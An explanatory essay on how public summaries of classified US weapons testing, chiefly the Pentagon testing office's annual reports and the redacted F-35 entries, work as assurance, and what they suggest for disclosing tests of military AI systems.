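# Unclassified summaries of military test results as assurance about AI systems

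## How weapons are tested and why the results are kept secret

An unclassified summary of military test results is a public account of testing whose full results stay classified or restricted. The best-known example is the annual report of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian official in the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War). The Director's office, DOT&E, oversees the trials of major American weapons and reports on them to the Secretary and to Congress. Congress created it in 1983, after auditors found that the armed services were testing their own purchases poorly and reporting the results selectively. Armed forces are now buying AI systems, and their governments may want to convince legislatures, allies and rivals that the testing is serious without revealing the results.

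### Two kinds of test

Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification, and operational testing checks whether it works in combat conditions. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman 1983), a Heritage Foundation paper, distinguishes the two partly by who runs them, with engineers and technicians running developmental tests in laboratory conditions and regular troops running operational tests in the field. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines operational test and evaluation (OT&E) as a field test under realistic combat conditions, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Before a major weapon goes into full production, a computer simulation or a review of design documents cannot replace that field test. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test, except in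 jobs they would also do in war.

The Javelin, a shoulder-fired antitank missile, shows why the second kind of test exists. The testing office required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them. Some of the carried missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because a wiring harness on a restraining pin was badly designed, and the Army redesigned the part. *Impact of DOD's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (1997), a report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes the case. At another point in the program, after more than 50 design changes, the Army had argued that passing technical tests was enough to show that the missile was suitable for combat.

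The difference between developmental and operational testing of weapons is easier to see with a familiar example. Suppose a city buys a new model of ambulance. The maker has shown on a track that it reaches the promised speed and stops within the promised distance, which is developmental testing. The city then gives several to ordinary crews for a winter month of real night shifts, which is operational testing.

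For an ambulance, *effectiveness* is whether the crew gets patients to hospital in time. The Department of Defense instruction that governs this testing, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), defines effectiveness for the unit equipped with the system, not for the machine alone. A fast ambulance is not effective if nobody can read its navigation screen at night.

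*Suitability* is whether the city can keep the ambulance in service. That includes whether it starts in the cold, whether the city's mechanics can repair it, and whether the stretchers fit the hospital doors. The Pentagon's list of suitability factors includes reliability, maintenance, safety, training and supply.

*Survivability* is the ability of a vehicle and its crew to withstand a crash or an attack and resume their work. Attacks on a military system may include cyberattacks and radio jamming as well as gunfire.

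A *deficiency* is a fault, such as a stretcher lock that jams below freezing, that testers record so that someone will correct it. Pentagon program managers must keep a tracker of deficiencies and hold regular review boards.

*Test adequacy* is a judgment about the trial, however the ambulance performed. Testing with two crews in a mild month would be inadequate even if the ambulance did well, while enough runs through a hard winter would make the test adequate even if it failed. A reader who sees in a public report that testing was "adequate" therefore can't yet tell whether the weapon works.

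The boundary between the two kinds of test is now less firm than the law suggests. The testing office's leadership wrote in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it wants to greatly reduce, and perhaps eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing so that weapons reach troops sooner. This makes it more important for outsiders to know which kind of test a published result came from.

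### Why Congress created an independent testing office

Before 1983 each service planned, ran, evaluated and reported its own operational tests, with limited supervision from Pentagon leaders. The National Research Council's *Operational Testing and System Acquisition* (1998) traces criticism of this arrangement back to the late 1960s. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to hand testing to commands independent of the weapons' developers. Testing improved, but auditors kept finding the same faults.

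On June 23, 1983, Conahan testified for GAO at a Senate committee hearing on a bill to create a director of operational testing. The testimony, *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (Conahan, 1983), began with the shortage of realistic test equipment. American simulators could imitate 61 percent of the surface-to-air missile radars a weapon might face, 27 percent of the radars on enemy interceptors, and none of the airborne or shipborne jammers. The Air Force approved new B-52 bomber electronics for production in July 1979 but did not start operational tests until June 1980. It had few of the simulators it needed for those tests, and some of them malfunctioned.

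Bad test results did not necessarily stop a weapon. In 1982 the Navy's operational testers noted that the F/A-18 had too short a range for its attack role, among other deficiencies, and recommended against approving it for service use. The Navy still recommended full production that December because it believed it had fixed the problems or would fix them.

Conahan's findings about the Congressional Data Sheets, short accounts of each weapon that the Pentagon sent to lawmakers, are the most relevant to public summaries. GAO had criticized the sheets in 1979 and 1980, and this time it reviewed 14 more. Every omission Conahan listed made the weapon look better than the testers had found it. The sheet on the Bradley armored vehicle did not mention its weak armor or lack of space for troops. The F/A-18 sheet left out the range problem. The Tomahawk cruise missile's sheet gave no number of flights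 or failures and overstated the accuracy of the conventionally armed version. The sheet on the Sergeant York, an air-defense gun, omitted the Army testers' finding that it was susceptible to electronic noise.

Bad news about a weapon can fail to reach Congress without anyone being dishonest. The National Research Council panel explained that program managers win promotion by moving a weapon to its next milestone, so their staffs have reason not to tell legislators everything if bad news could delay or end the program. The panel wrote that Congress's recognition of this incentive was a primary reason it created the testing office. Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019) quotes Senator William Roth, one of the bill's sponsors, saying of both uniformed and civilian personnel that "their names, their reputations are at stake". A congressional staffer quoted by Asman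 compared the Pentagon to "students who not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well."

Congress passed the law in September 1983, and the office opened that November. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes vehement objections to the law from the Pentagon's leadership. The President appoints the Director from civilian life, with Senate confirmation. The Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, may not take charge of developmental testing, and can see any test record in the department. Each year the office publishes an oversight list of the programs whose test plans it must approve and whose results it evaluates. The published list leaves out classified programs, which the office names only to the officials responsible for them.

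A separate section of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Director to report, at the end of operational testing, whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The department may not move a major weapon into full production until the congressional defense committees have that report, and they must receive exactly the text that went to the Secretary. This requirement keeps problems from being left out before a report reaches Congress, as the Bradley's armor problem was.

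The office took some years to become independent in practice. GAO found in 1987 that it had copied many of its reports verbatim from the services' documents, which officials there admitted and blamed on a shortage of staff. In 1997, after studying 13 weapons, GAO concluded that the office's oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely, and that its effectiveness rested on its independence, including its right to report directly to Congress.

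Many officials in the military services thought the extra tests were unnecessary or too expensive for their test budgets, and a Pentagon advisory panel concluded in 1993 that the testing office got in the way of acquisition reform. In 1995 a House committee recommended abolishing the office. *Operational Test and Evaluation* (Pryor 1995), a speech by a senator who had helped write the 1983 law, condemned the proposal as a return to students grading their own exams. In the auditors' view, the services were willing to accept more risk when deciding on production, while the testing office wanted fewer unknowns. The two sides disagreed about how much certainty was worth paying for, so the services may have resisted some tests for reasons other than fear of failing them. The office has no veto, and the Pentagon can buy a weapon even after the office reports that it is ineffective.

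### Three levels of release

A test result can sit at one of three levels, and a single trial usually produces material for all of them.

Classified information is information whose release could damage national security. Executive Order 13526 sets the rules, and *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*, a 2026 National Archives post from the Information Security Oversight Office, still describes it as the governing text. Officials mark a document Confidential if they expect its disclosure to cause damage, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect exceptionally grave damage. A missile's hit rate, or the jamming that defeats a radar, qualifies for classification because an enemy could use it directly.

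Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that the government cannot publish freely even though it is not classified. It includes material that laws or policies require agencies to safeguard, such as a manufacturer's proprietary data or technical details under export control. The restrictions protect companies, individuals and government operations as well as military advantage. An unclassified test report may therefore still be withheld from the public. Since 2022, Congress has required a fully public version of the Director's annual report whenever the main version contains classified information or CUI.

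Public information is unrestricted, so a government must assume that rivals will read what it releases. Releasing it supports accountability by letting taxpayers, journalists and legislators without clearances see some of what the testers did.

Officials release restricted material to the public by writing a separate summary or by redacting the original, which means removing passages or figures. It is good practice to mark redactions so that readers know where something is missing. When omissions are unmarked, as in the 1983 data sheets, readers cannot tell a weapon with an undisclosed problem from one with no problem to report.

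### The problem, and four questions

The Pentagon's definition of scientific rigor includes full transparency about test details, "so that others may reproduce and extend the findings." This can work inside the department because the Department of Defense instruction gives people with a clearance and a need to know prompt access to the data. Citizens and foreign governments can neither see the data nor repeat the test. They need assurance, meaning evidence that gives outsiders grounds to believe a claim they cannot fully check, and the strongest evidence would be the results themselves.

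Publishing test results leaks information about a weapon's performance to rivals, even without exact figures. The 1997 auditors' report, a public document, recorded that a bomb called the Sensor Fuzed Weapon became less effective as the aircraft's altitude and dive angle and the weapon's time of flight increased. That finding includes no hit rate, but a defender who reads it knows to force the bombers higher. According to the same report, a new model of the Apache helicopter was about eight times as survivable in trials as the old one. This leaks less, because a ratio reveals the improvement but not the starting point. A GAO witness who testified on the testing office's work warned the panel that he would have to keep to "a rather general level" to stay unclassified, and offered to answer the rest in closed session.

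AI systems present the same difficulty. For example, a published table might show that software for finding vehicles in drone footage is highly accurate in daylight but performs poorly in snow. The table would be good evidence of careful testing, but an enemy could also use it to decide when to move. If the government publishes only a statement that its testing was rigorous, it reveals nothing useful to an enemy, but a government that had barely tested the software could publish the same statement.

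In its first public report, *Operational Test and Evaluation Report FY 1983*, DOT&E announced that it would not discuss the performance or deficiencies of specific weapons, and would write instead about how the services conducted the tests and what limited them. Some entries are surprisingly frank about the tests. For example, the Army had planned to test a new field radio with about 20 sets over 11 weeks, but tested only four sets over four weeks.

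Four questions help in judging any summary of this kind. The entry on the Sergeant York gun serves as a trial run.

1. **Who tested what?** The answer should identify the version of the system, the conditions and the testers, and how far the testers stood from the people selling it. The Army's operational test agency assessed a single improved prototype at Fort Bliss, Texas, in June and July 1983.
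2. **What problems did they admit?** Faults in the weapon and faults in the test are different admissions, and a summary may contain only one of them. Here the office admitted a good deal about the test. The prototype was available for 11 days, only eight of the 15 devices needed to track positions were on hand, and the gun fired no live rounds at aircraft because no suitable drones existed.
3. **What did they withhold?** They withheld everything about how well the gun performed, and the opening summary of the report told readers so.
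4. **Could anyone check the withheld part?** The public text was the unclassified version of a report to Congress, so lawmakers had a route to more. GAO's auditors could read the Army testers' findings too, which is how the Senate had already heard about the electronic noise. The Soviet Union, whose aircraft the gun was meant to shoot down, had only the public version.

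## The Pentagon testing office's report for fiscal 2025

In March 2026 the testing office published its report on fiscal 2025, the twelve months that ended on September 30, 2025. Most of the report's roughly 380 pages are short entries on individual weapons and systems, arranged by military service. It opens with an executive summary that gives totals, and an appendix at the end names the programs on the oversight list, the test plans the office approved and the reports it wrote during the year.

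### Who receives the report, and who may reply

Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires the Director to send the annual report by January 31 to the Secretary of Defense, the under secretaries for weapons buying and for research, the secretaries of the military departments, and Congress, all at the same time. In 1994 Congress amended the law to require an unclassified version whenever the main report is classified, and in 2002 it told the Director to assess the year's waivers of testing requirements and departures from them. In 2016 it set the report to end in January 2021, but it postponed that date twice and dropped it in December 2021.

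DOT&E (2026) announced that the fiscal 2025 report had gone to Congress and the Secretary on March 13, six weeks after the deadline.

Before 2019 the service secretaries could comment on the report if they wished. Since then the Director has had to ask for their comments and print whatever they send as an appendix. He sets the deadline, and if a reply does not arrive he may publish without it but must tell readers that it is missing. In the fiscal 2025 report the Navy's comments were missing, and DOT&E printed a note in their place promising to post online any response that arrived by March 16, three days after the report went to Congress. The office sharply criticized some Navy programs, and readers of the printed report have only the office's account of those disputes, though the note should keep them from assuming that the Navy agreed.

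A different law, cited by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), requires the Pentagon to post online any report that it must by law send to Congress. POGO raised the point after the testing office removed the menu of annual reports from its publications page. The menu has since returned, and the office now lists every annual report back to fiscal 2000. Readers can use the archive to check whether a problem that the office recorded one year is still there the next.

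### The totals

The office had 173 systems on its oversight list on September 30, 2025. The list had held 237 to 266 programs from fiscal 2021 through 2024, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), before a review removed or merged many of them.

Two kinds of document need the office's approval. A test strategy sets out how the military will test a program over several years, and a test plan covers a particular trial. During the year the office approved 28 strategies and 87 test plans, and refused one strategy. It may also have refused one test plan, which the executive summary includes in one count of refusals but omits from another two pages earlier. The appendix names only one refused document, the Integrated Master Test Plan, version 26.1. The stated reason was a lack of resources for checking the computer simulations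 on which the evaluation would depend.

Refusals are rare partly because the office can approve a plan on conditions instead, and commonly does. It may require, for example, that the service test every intended capability or cover more of the places where troops would use the system, including arctic and tropical ones. The appendix lists the approved plans but not their conditions, so an outsider can count 87 approvals but can't tell how many were conditional.

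The office also wrote 43 reports: 28 evaluations of particular systems, a classified assessment of missile defense, and 14 special reports or answers to Congress. The table shows the verdicts from the 28 evaluations. The office does not reach every verdict in every evaluation, so the number of systems differs from row to row.

| Verdict | Systems judged | Yes | Partly | No | "Yes" in fiscal 2016–24 |
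|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing adequate | 26 | 16 | 6 | 4 | Similar proportions |
| Effective | 11 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 89 of 167 |
| Suitable | 13 | 3 | 2 | 8 | 77 of 159 |
| Survivable | 12 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 40 of 132 |

The share of systems judged effective fell from 53 percent to 36 percent, though with only 11 systems, chance alone would produce a figure that low about one year in five. The share judged suitable fell further, from 48 percent to 23 percent, which the office blamed on unreliable hardware and software, safety problems and poor training. The share judged survivable rose from 30 percent to 50 percent. Most of the systems that fell short did so because they were vulnerable to cyberattack, the non-explosive threat that testers try most often.

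In ten of the 28 evaluations, early testing had not produced enough data for the office to judge one or more of effectiveness, suitability and survivability, so it described the system's progress instead. In eight evaluations, the office had never planned to judge one or more of these qualities, because an earlier report had covered them or they were out of scope.

Because of those missing verdicts, "four of 11 systems were effective" is a pass rate only for the weapons that were far enough along for the office to judge. Anyone using the totals as assurance could mistake it for a pass rate for all the year's weapons.

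### Why testing fell short

The office gave six causes for the ten verdicts of "partly adequate" or "not adequate":

- the service fielded the system early without operational testing;
- the version under test differed from the version going to troops;
- the testers did not carry out the trial as planned;
- the simulations were not good enough;
- the trial produced too little data for rigorous analysis;
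- the test range or its instruments could not create realistic conditions.

Two entries illustrate these causes. The Navy has fielded five successive configurations of the MQ-4C Triton, a large surveillance drone, without any operational testing of their effectiveness or suitability. The Army tested three prototypes of its LTAMDS air-defense radar in the second half of 2024, but the office found that the simulations were not valid for that test, so the trial provided no evidence of how well the radar would work against tactical ballistic missiles.

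Limits on test ranges are harder for a single program to fix. Testing SEWIP, the Navy's shipboard electronic-warfare system, requires equipment that imitates the most demanding enemy missiles and radars. Several of these imitators do not exist in usable form, and the office has recommended paying for better ones in every annual report since fiscal 2021. Admitting this puts the United States at some disadvantage, because a rival learns, at least in outline, which of its weapons the Americans cannot yet rehearse against.

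### What "adequate" and "not effective" tell an outsider

In fiscal 2025, the office reached both good and bad verdicts on systems that had been adequately tested. It reported that its staff observed the testing of the Next Generation Jammer, a pod that Navy aircraft carry to disrupt enemy radar, and that the testing followed approved plans. The office judged the testing adequate but found the jammer too unreliable to be suitable for operational missions. The John Lewis class of refueling ships also completed operational testing, and the office found the ships effective and suitable.

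An "adequate" verdict can also carry a condition that the executive summary doesn't show. The office judged the jammer trial adequate for assessing effectiveness "against the threats used in the test", given the ranges available. Those ranges could not reproduce the crowded radio signals of a modern battlefield or the newest enemy systems, so the office used simulation data to fill the gap.

An outsider learns more from a finding that a system is not effective. The office uses it when a system cannot complete a main mission, is too unreliable to do so, or performs poorly in some realistic conditions against the targets it is meant for. The finding is evidence about the testing as well as the system's performance, because a trial designed to be passed, or an office that wanted to please the services, would rarely produce it.

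That evidence is limited because a weapon can fail a poor test. The LTAMDS trial departed from its approved plan and its simulations were not valid, yet the office still concluded that the radar is "not currently suitable" because it broke down too often and took too long to set up and pack away. Three prototypes and six months were enough to show that, but showing that the radar can defeat a ballistic missile attack would take many more trials, or simulations checked against real flights. Finding a fault takes less testing than ruling faults out, so a negative verdict is good evidence that the testers were honest but weaker evidence that they were thorough.

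Negative verdicts also reveal more than positive ones. The executive summary does not name the three systems that were not effective. In the entries on individual systems, the office discloses more about reliability than about combat performance. It published the radar's long setup times but put its assessment of the radar's effectiveness against aircraft in a classified report. It disclosed that soldiers complained of noxious gas and extreme heat from the Army's new rifle and machine gun, and that most machine guns fitted with the new electronic sight did not keep their aim. It put the details of what the ammunition does to its targets in a classified annex.

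Information about reliability can help an enemy. For example, someone who reads that a radar is slow to pack up knows that it will be easier to hit.

The office does sometimes publish a combat result. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* reports that the entry on the GBU-57, the very heavy bomb the Air Force dropped on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, includes the finding that the bombs "guided accurately to their aimpoints, and functioned as intended". The Air Force had just shown the weapon publicly, and the result was flattering. Neither is true of most systems, so the GBU-57 is a poor guide to what the office will normally release.

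### How an entry is built

A full entry opens with a summary of the year, then describes the system, its mission, and the program's history, including the main contractors. A "Test Adequacy" section follows, then a "Performance" section with a heading for each verdict, and finally a list of recommendations to the service. The law requires the Director to describe the status of testing for each program covered, and the office does so in these entries.

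The report often covers programs in less detail once they have left the oversight list. The M10 Booker was an armored vehicle with a 105 mm gun that the Army planned to give to infantry brigades. The Army finished operational and live-fire testing in early 2025 but canceled the vehicle in June, and the office dropped it from the list in July. Its entry has no section on test adequacy or performance, so readers cannot learn from the report what the tests found.

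In May 2025 the Navy fired 30 Mk 48 torpedoes in two fleet exercises, and 12 of them carried new software undergoing operational testing. The office stopped overseeing the torpedo's operational testing in July, so it never evaluated the results.

### One entry taken apart

Three entries seemed worth a closer reading because the systems involve autonomy or computed aiming. The fire-control sight on the Army's new rifle combines a laser rangefinder with a small computer that calculates where to aim, which is far from autonomy. The MQ-25 Stingray, an unmanned tanker aircraft for carriers, had not started operational testing. The best choice is the Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which the report lists as Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare Increment 1.

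After launch, LRASM flies to a set point using GPS, then uses its own sensors to find a target ship, identify it and steer into it. It is a fair stand-in for the AI systems that will need the same kind of summary, since the main question is how often the missile picks the right ship when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

The Navy fielded the current version, LRASM 1.1, in November 2023 based on earlier trials, before starting the full operational test, which was still under way at the end of fiscal 2025. The office had sent a classified report on the missile in April 2023. The table groups the main statements in the entry by the information they give the reader.

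| What the office reported | Kind of statement |
|---|---|
| The operational test combines missile firings, simulations and cyberattack trials | Method |
| In March 2025, F/A-18 aircraft fired seven test missiles together at a moving target at sea | Method |
| That scenario was more realistic and more demanding than earlier trials | Method |
| In May 2025 the Navy ran a cooperative search for cyber weaknesses, and a simulated attack was to follow | Method |
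| The Navy started collecting data in July 2024 because the full test plan, which the office approved in March 2025, was not ready | Method and admitted problem |
| All firings so far took place in benign environmental and threat conditions | Admitted problem |
| A July 2024 attempt to fire a complete missile did not yield the required data | Admitted problem |
| Without such a firing, the Navy will struggle to validate its simulations of the damage the missile does | Admitted problem |
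| The Navy had yet to submit an adequate plan for testing that damage | Admitted problem |
| The results of the seven-missile firing will appear in a classified report in fiscal 2026 | Withheld result |
| Data are too limited to assess effectiveness, lethality, suitability or survivability | No verdict yet |

The "Test Adequacy" section has 17 sentences and the "Performance" section has two, neither of which gives a result. There is no public information on how many of the seven missiles hit the target or on the missile's ability to tell one ship from another.

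The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse, but the difference matters to outsiders. The withheld result exists, so people with a clearance can read it, and Congress can in principle check it now. The verdict is missing because the office thinks it has too little evidence to reach one yet, so nobody knows the answer, including the Navy units that already have the missile. The "limited data" sentence shows that the office has no full verdict, but it does not reveal what the office concluded in its classified report of April 2023.

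The admissions are the most informative part. An office trying to make LRASM look good would not have written that every firing so far took place in benign conditions. Those conditions also limit what the missile's record shows, because sensors that recognize a ship in easy conditions may do worse against jamming or decoys. The Navy is relying on simulations for the harder cases. In its fiscal 2024 report, the office asked the Navy to finish checking those simulations, and it repeats the request as the first recommendation in the new entry.

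The entry answers some of the four questions from the first section better than others. The Navy tested version 1.1 from one type of aircraft, under a plan that the testing office approved. The entry omits whether the office's staff watched the March firing, though entries on other systems usually include this. It reports problems with the testing but none with the missile. It clearly marks the withheld results, which Congress can check in the classified report but a foreign government cannot.

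A rival reading the report still learns that the Navy practices firing LRASM in salvos of seven, and that a version with longer range and a beyond-line-of-sight data link was due to reach units in late fiscal 2026. From the sentence that best shows the office's candor, it might also conclude that the Americans aren't sure how the missile would perform in a contested fight, which could weaken deterrence a little.

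The MQ-25 entry contains even more detail about method, yet reveals less sensitive information because there are no results to protect. In December 2022 the Navy decided that it could approve the drone for its next stage of production using data from a prototype that Boeing owned, operated and paid for. The testing office judged that evidence inadequate and published its reasons. The prototype had a different internal structure, fuel system and communications from the planned aircraft. Boeing flew it from its own ground station, whereas the fleet will use one from Lockheed Martin. Nobody intended the flights as an operational assessment at the time, and the testing office did not observe them.

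A reader without a clearance can follow that argument and judge whether it is sound. The entry gives only "insufficient data" for effectiveness, suitability and survivability, but it is still strong evidence of the office's independence, because an office that treated its review as a formality would have approved an easier path.

### Grouping as a form of redaction

A tester can also hide individual results by publishing only a combined one. Suppose a military sends teams to break into nine of its own networks, and three attempts succeed. Naming the three networks would show attackers which ones to target. If the military publishes only "three of nine", the public still learns that the tests happened and that some networks failed, but an attacker who picks one of the nine at random has a one-in-three chance of choosing a weak one.

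Grouping hides individual results only when the results are mixed. "Nine of nine" reveals the result for every network, whatever other details the report omits. Grouping also can't hide the result for a single system, because there are no others to group it with.

The Cyber Assessment Program chapter, which starts on printed page 293, is the clearest example in the report. Congress set the program up in fiscal 2003 to find out whether military commands can keep operating under cyberattack. The office pays for red teams, groups of government hackers who imitate an enemy, and for analysts who study what happens. In fiscal 2025 it supported more than 70 events. DOT&E broke them down this way:

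| Type of event | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get physical access to secure facilities | 9 |
| Assessments of effects on missions during exercises | 16 |
| Cooperative tests of network security and tabletop exercises | 12 |
| Assessments of the military's own cyber, electronic and similar weapons | 12 |
| Long-running campaigns inside networks | 6 |
| Special assessments | 17 |

For most types of test, the office named the commands that took part. The nine physical tests, for example, covered the Army, the Navy (twice), Northern Command (twice), and the Africa, Indo-Pacific, Transportation and Strategic commands. The office wrote that the teams found serious weaknesses at "multiple" facilities, which let them go on to reach computer systems. It didn't link these findings to particular commands, so readers can't tell whether Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces,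 did very well or very badly.

The chapter openly describes some shared faults. The office found gaps in how ships report and classify cyber incidents, how the services pass cyber intelligence to each other, and how operators report incidents on highly classified networks. It also acknowledged that commanders allowed only controlled, low-impact simulated attacks because they were wary of disrupting their training. A real enemy would not be limited in this way, so the tests probably understate the damage it could do.

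Grouping the findings leaves out useful evidence, though. The office wrote in one sentence that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there, and that they need more resources. Better defenses could explain the difficulty, but so could weaker red teams. The office published no counts of attempts and successes. Yearly counts would help distinguish the two explanations, and pooling them would avoid naming any network.

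The public version also weakens accountability because it doesn't name the commands. If one command failed the same test three years in a row, readers couldn't tell that the findings all concerned it. Congress would need the classified reports to see this. The office lists several of them by title in its appendix, including one on Central Command and another on Transportation Command.

When a system was not grouped with others, the office had to hide its results differently. It wrote six reports on the Joint Fires Network, a system for passing targeting information between forces, and disclosed only that they identified potential vulnerabilities and helped the developers fix problems early. In another case, it disclosed weaknesses that exposed Air Force research data but gave the location only as "a specific Air Force complex".

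Grouping findings also withholds information without marking the omission, because a pooled finding looks complete. The office was more explicit in its list of approved test plans, where two entries read only "Classified Test Plan" and a third reads "Classified Test and Evaluation Plan". These entries disclose almost nothing, but a member of Congress can ask about a specific one.

### The report on testing AI survivability

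The appendix also lists a report on AI, *Testing for Artificial Intelligence System Survivability*, which the office completed in March 2025. The Senate Armed Services Committee had requested it in the committee's report on the defense authorization bill for fiscal 2025.

Survivability covers more for an AI system than armor does for a vehicle. SERC's *Framework for AI Resilience through Evaluation of Systems and Technology*, a summary of work at a Pentagon-sponsored university research center, describes resilience as the ability to withstand disruption, recover from it and adapt to it. Testers therefore need to watch how the system changes in unfamiliar conditions, as well as how far its accuracy falls. For example, an image recognizer that loses some accuracy in fog might still be usable if it warns its operators, but dangerous if it keeps reporting high confidence.

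The Senate report does not appear to be public. DOT&E does not list it among the annual reports on its website, and no copy seems to be available elsewhere. The office may have no duty to publish it. The requirement for an unclassified version covers the annual report, and the posting rule that POGO cites covers reports required by law. It is debatable whether a request in a committee's report counts as a legal requirement. Outsiders know the title, the month and who asked for the report, but not whether its contents are classified or the office just hasn't posted them.

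The annual report contains only a few scattered details on the subject. In October 2024 the cyber program joined an event at a Navy warfare center that set attacking and defending AI tools against each other. It also held three working groups on methods for assessing AI and on teams that specialize in attacking AI. Another part of the office examined 38 projects on AI in electronic warfare and produced 19 reports, which it combined into a compendium for testers and intelligence agencies.

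The most ordinary use of AI in the report is at the headquarters that defends North America, where staff wanted large language models to summarize documents. A test team wrote procedures for doing this without introducing errors, watched staff use a draft, and ran a field test. The office expected the project to finish in early 2026. The office published no error rate for summaries made with or without the procedures, though publishing one seems unlikely to help an enemy.

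In its chapter on resources, the office wrote that the testing workforce needs people skilled in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also called for realistic simulated ranges for autonomous systems. Both passages concern the military's capacity to test AI at all. The office's one report on how to test AI under attack apparently is not public.

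## The F-35 reports: one public version, one restricted

Readers can see what the testing office left out of its public fiscal 2021 report, but not what it left out of the fiscal 2025 one. On January 27, 2022, the office released the public version of its fiscal 2021 annual report. It also produced a version marked as CUI, intended only for Defense Department and congressional staff. A fully classified version also existed. Inside Defense reported that POGO obtained the CUI version and published it, so anyone can now compare it with the public version.

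Journalists and campaigners made the closest comparison of public and restricted reports for the F-35, a single-seat stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds in three variants. The F-35A is for the Air Force, the F-35B can land vertically and is mainly for the Marines, and the F-35C flies from aircraft carriers. The F-35 program is the most expensive weapons program in American history.

### Marked and unmarked cuts

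In the public version, the office noted in its sections on 22 programs that it had removed controlled information. Breaking Defense reviewed the restricted version and found controlled text or recommendations on 58 programs (*Pentagon restricted known info about F-35 in controversial 'controlled' tester report*), so readers of the public version had no warning about at least 36 of them.

Marking only some cuts misleads readers more than marking none. A wary reader will suspect every entry in a report with no notes, but if 22 programs have notes, the same reader would reasonably conclude that the other entries were complete. The office could have added the missing notes with almost no harm to security, because a rival would learn very little from the words "controlled information removed."

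### What the office removed from the F-35 entry

POGO's *F-35 Program Stagnated in 2021 but DOD Testing Office Hiding Full Extent of Problem* and Breaking Defense list the differences between the two F-35 entries. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | Restricted version | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Unresolved deficiencies | 845, six of them in the most serious category | No count |
| Where the faults were | Weapons, sensor fusion, communication and navigation, cybersecurity, targeting | Only that they needed "software modifications and additional time and resources" |
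| Availability | 61 percent on average against a goal of 65, with a table of rates at each base | Rates leveled off, then declined late in the year |
| F-35A flight hours between critical failures | 11.2, against a standard of 20 and down from 16.8 the year before | The standard, a trend arrow, and "yes" or "no" for meeting it |
| Aircraft without a working engine | 52 in late September 2021 | Removed |
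| Weapons the jet can carry | Listed | Removed |

The restricted version had eight charts and the public one had two. The public version's reliability chart also used abbreviations that the office did not explain.

Replacing a number with an arrow and a "no" is a sensible way to redact in principle, because readers still learn that the aircraft fell short, but it hides by how much. A fleet with 19 hours between critical failures, just short of the standard, would get the same "no" as one with 11.2 hours, barely more than half the standard.

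The office also removed explanations from the public version, and one of these omissions was worse than omitting a figure. The restricted version explained that availability had risen for a time because program officials rushed spare parts to some units and because new jets from the factory did not yet need major repairs. Neither meant that the F-35 had become more reliable. Readers of the public version learned that availability had leveled off, but not what had temporarily raised it.

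Other cuts concerned software. The office had written that the program did not pay for enough regression testing, which checks that new code has not broken functions that used to work. It had made similar criticisms in earlier public reports.

### Adversaries or embarrassment

Raymond O'Toole, then the acting Director, said he wanted to give Congress and the Secretary details that "shouldn't wind up in our adversaries' hands." Dan Grazier of POGO called this reason disingenuous. He agreed that some facts should stay secret, such as how large the F-35 appears on radar or exactly where its software is vulnerable. But he thought the removed details embarrassed the Pentagon and its contractors without giving an enemy any technical advantage.

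O'Toole's reason fits some of the cuts. It best fits the table of availability at each base, since an enemy would like to know which squadrons could put the most aircraft in the air. It fits the list of faulty areas less well, because "fusion" and "cybersecurity" are broad areas that any attacker would target anyway.

Keeping information from rivals does not explain the other cuts well. The count of 845 deficiencies does not reveal what any of the faults are. Anyone could find the weapons list with a web search, and witnesses had discussed the engine shortage in congressional hearings. GAO had already published more revealing readiness figures in July 2021. In 2020, the full mission capable rate, the share of aircraft able to fly every mission assigned to them, was 54 percent for the F-35A, 15 percent for the F-35B and 6.8 percent for the F-35C. A rival who had read those figures would have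 gained little from a fleet-wide average of 61 percent on an easier measure.

Grazier's explanation covers more of the cuts, including the availability and reliability figures, the engine shortage and the deficiency count. But it doesn't explain why the office removed the weapons list or the statement that the services had declared all three variants ready for initial operations, since neither is embarrassing. Breaking Defense suggested that the office cut the passage about the variants because it said the jet was designed to survive and operate until about 2025.

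A third possibility is that officials marked whole passages as controlled without weighing each sentence. That would explain the mixture of sensitive, embarrassing and trivial cuts, though no published evidence establishes how the office chose what to cut. POGO alleges that the office gave in to pressure from the services but does not describe how they applied it. It quotes Tom Christie, Director from 2001 to 2005, saying that a Director can ignore the services' directives.

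Whatever the motive, the office removed some of its best evidence that the testing was serious. "11.2 hours against a standard of 20" shows an outsider that somebody measured the failures and reported a bad result. The deficiency count is weaker evidence. It fell from 871 to 845 in a year, but POGO pointed out that a count alone can't show progress. At a 2018 review meeting, officials had downgraded one of the most serious faults to a lesser category with "no plan to correct" it.

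### The 2022 amendment and the return to one report

Several members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, Lloyd Austin, to complain that the public version was of little use to outside overseers. Four Democrats on the House oversight committee asked him to review the restricted version and release more of it.

The law already required an unclassified version of any classified annual report. A few years earlier, POGO had heard that the office might send Congress its fiscal 2018 report only in classified form, which the office denied. POGO wrote to the Director at the time, Robert Behler, that doing so would break the law. But controlled unclassified information (CUI) is unclassified, so the office could have technically complied by sending Congress a classified report and a CUI version, and publishing nothing.

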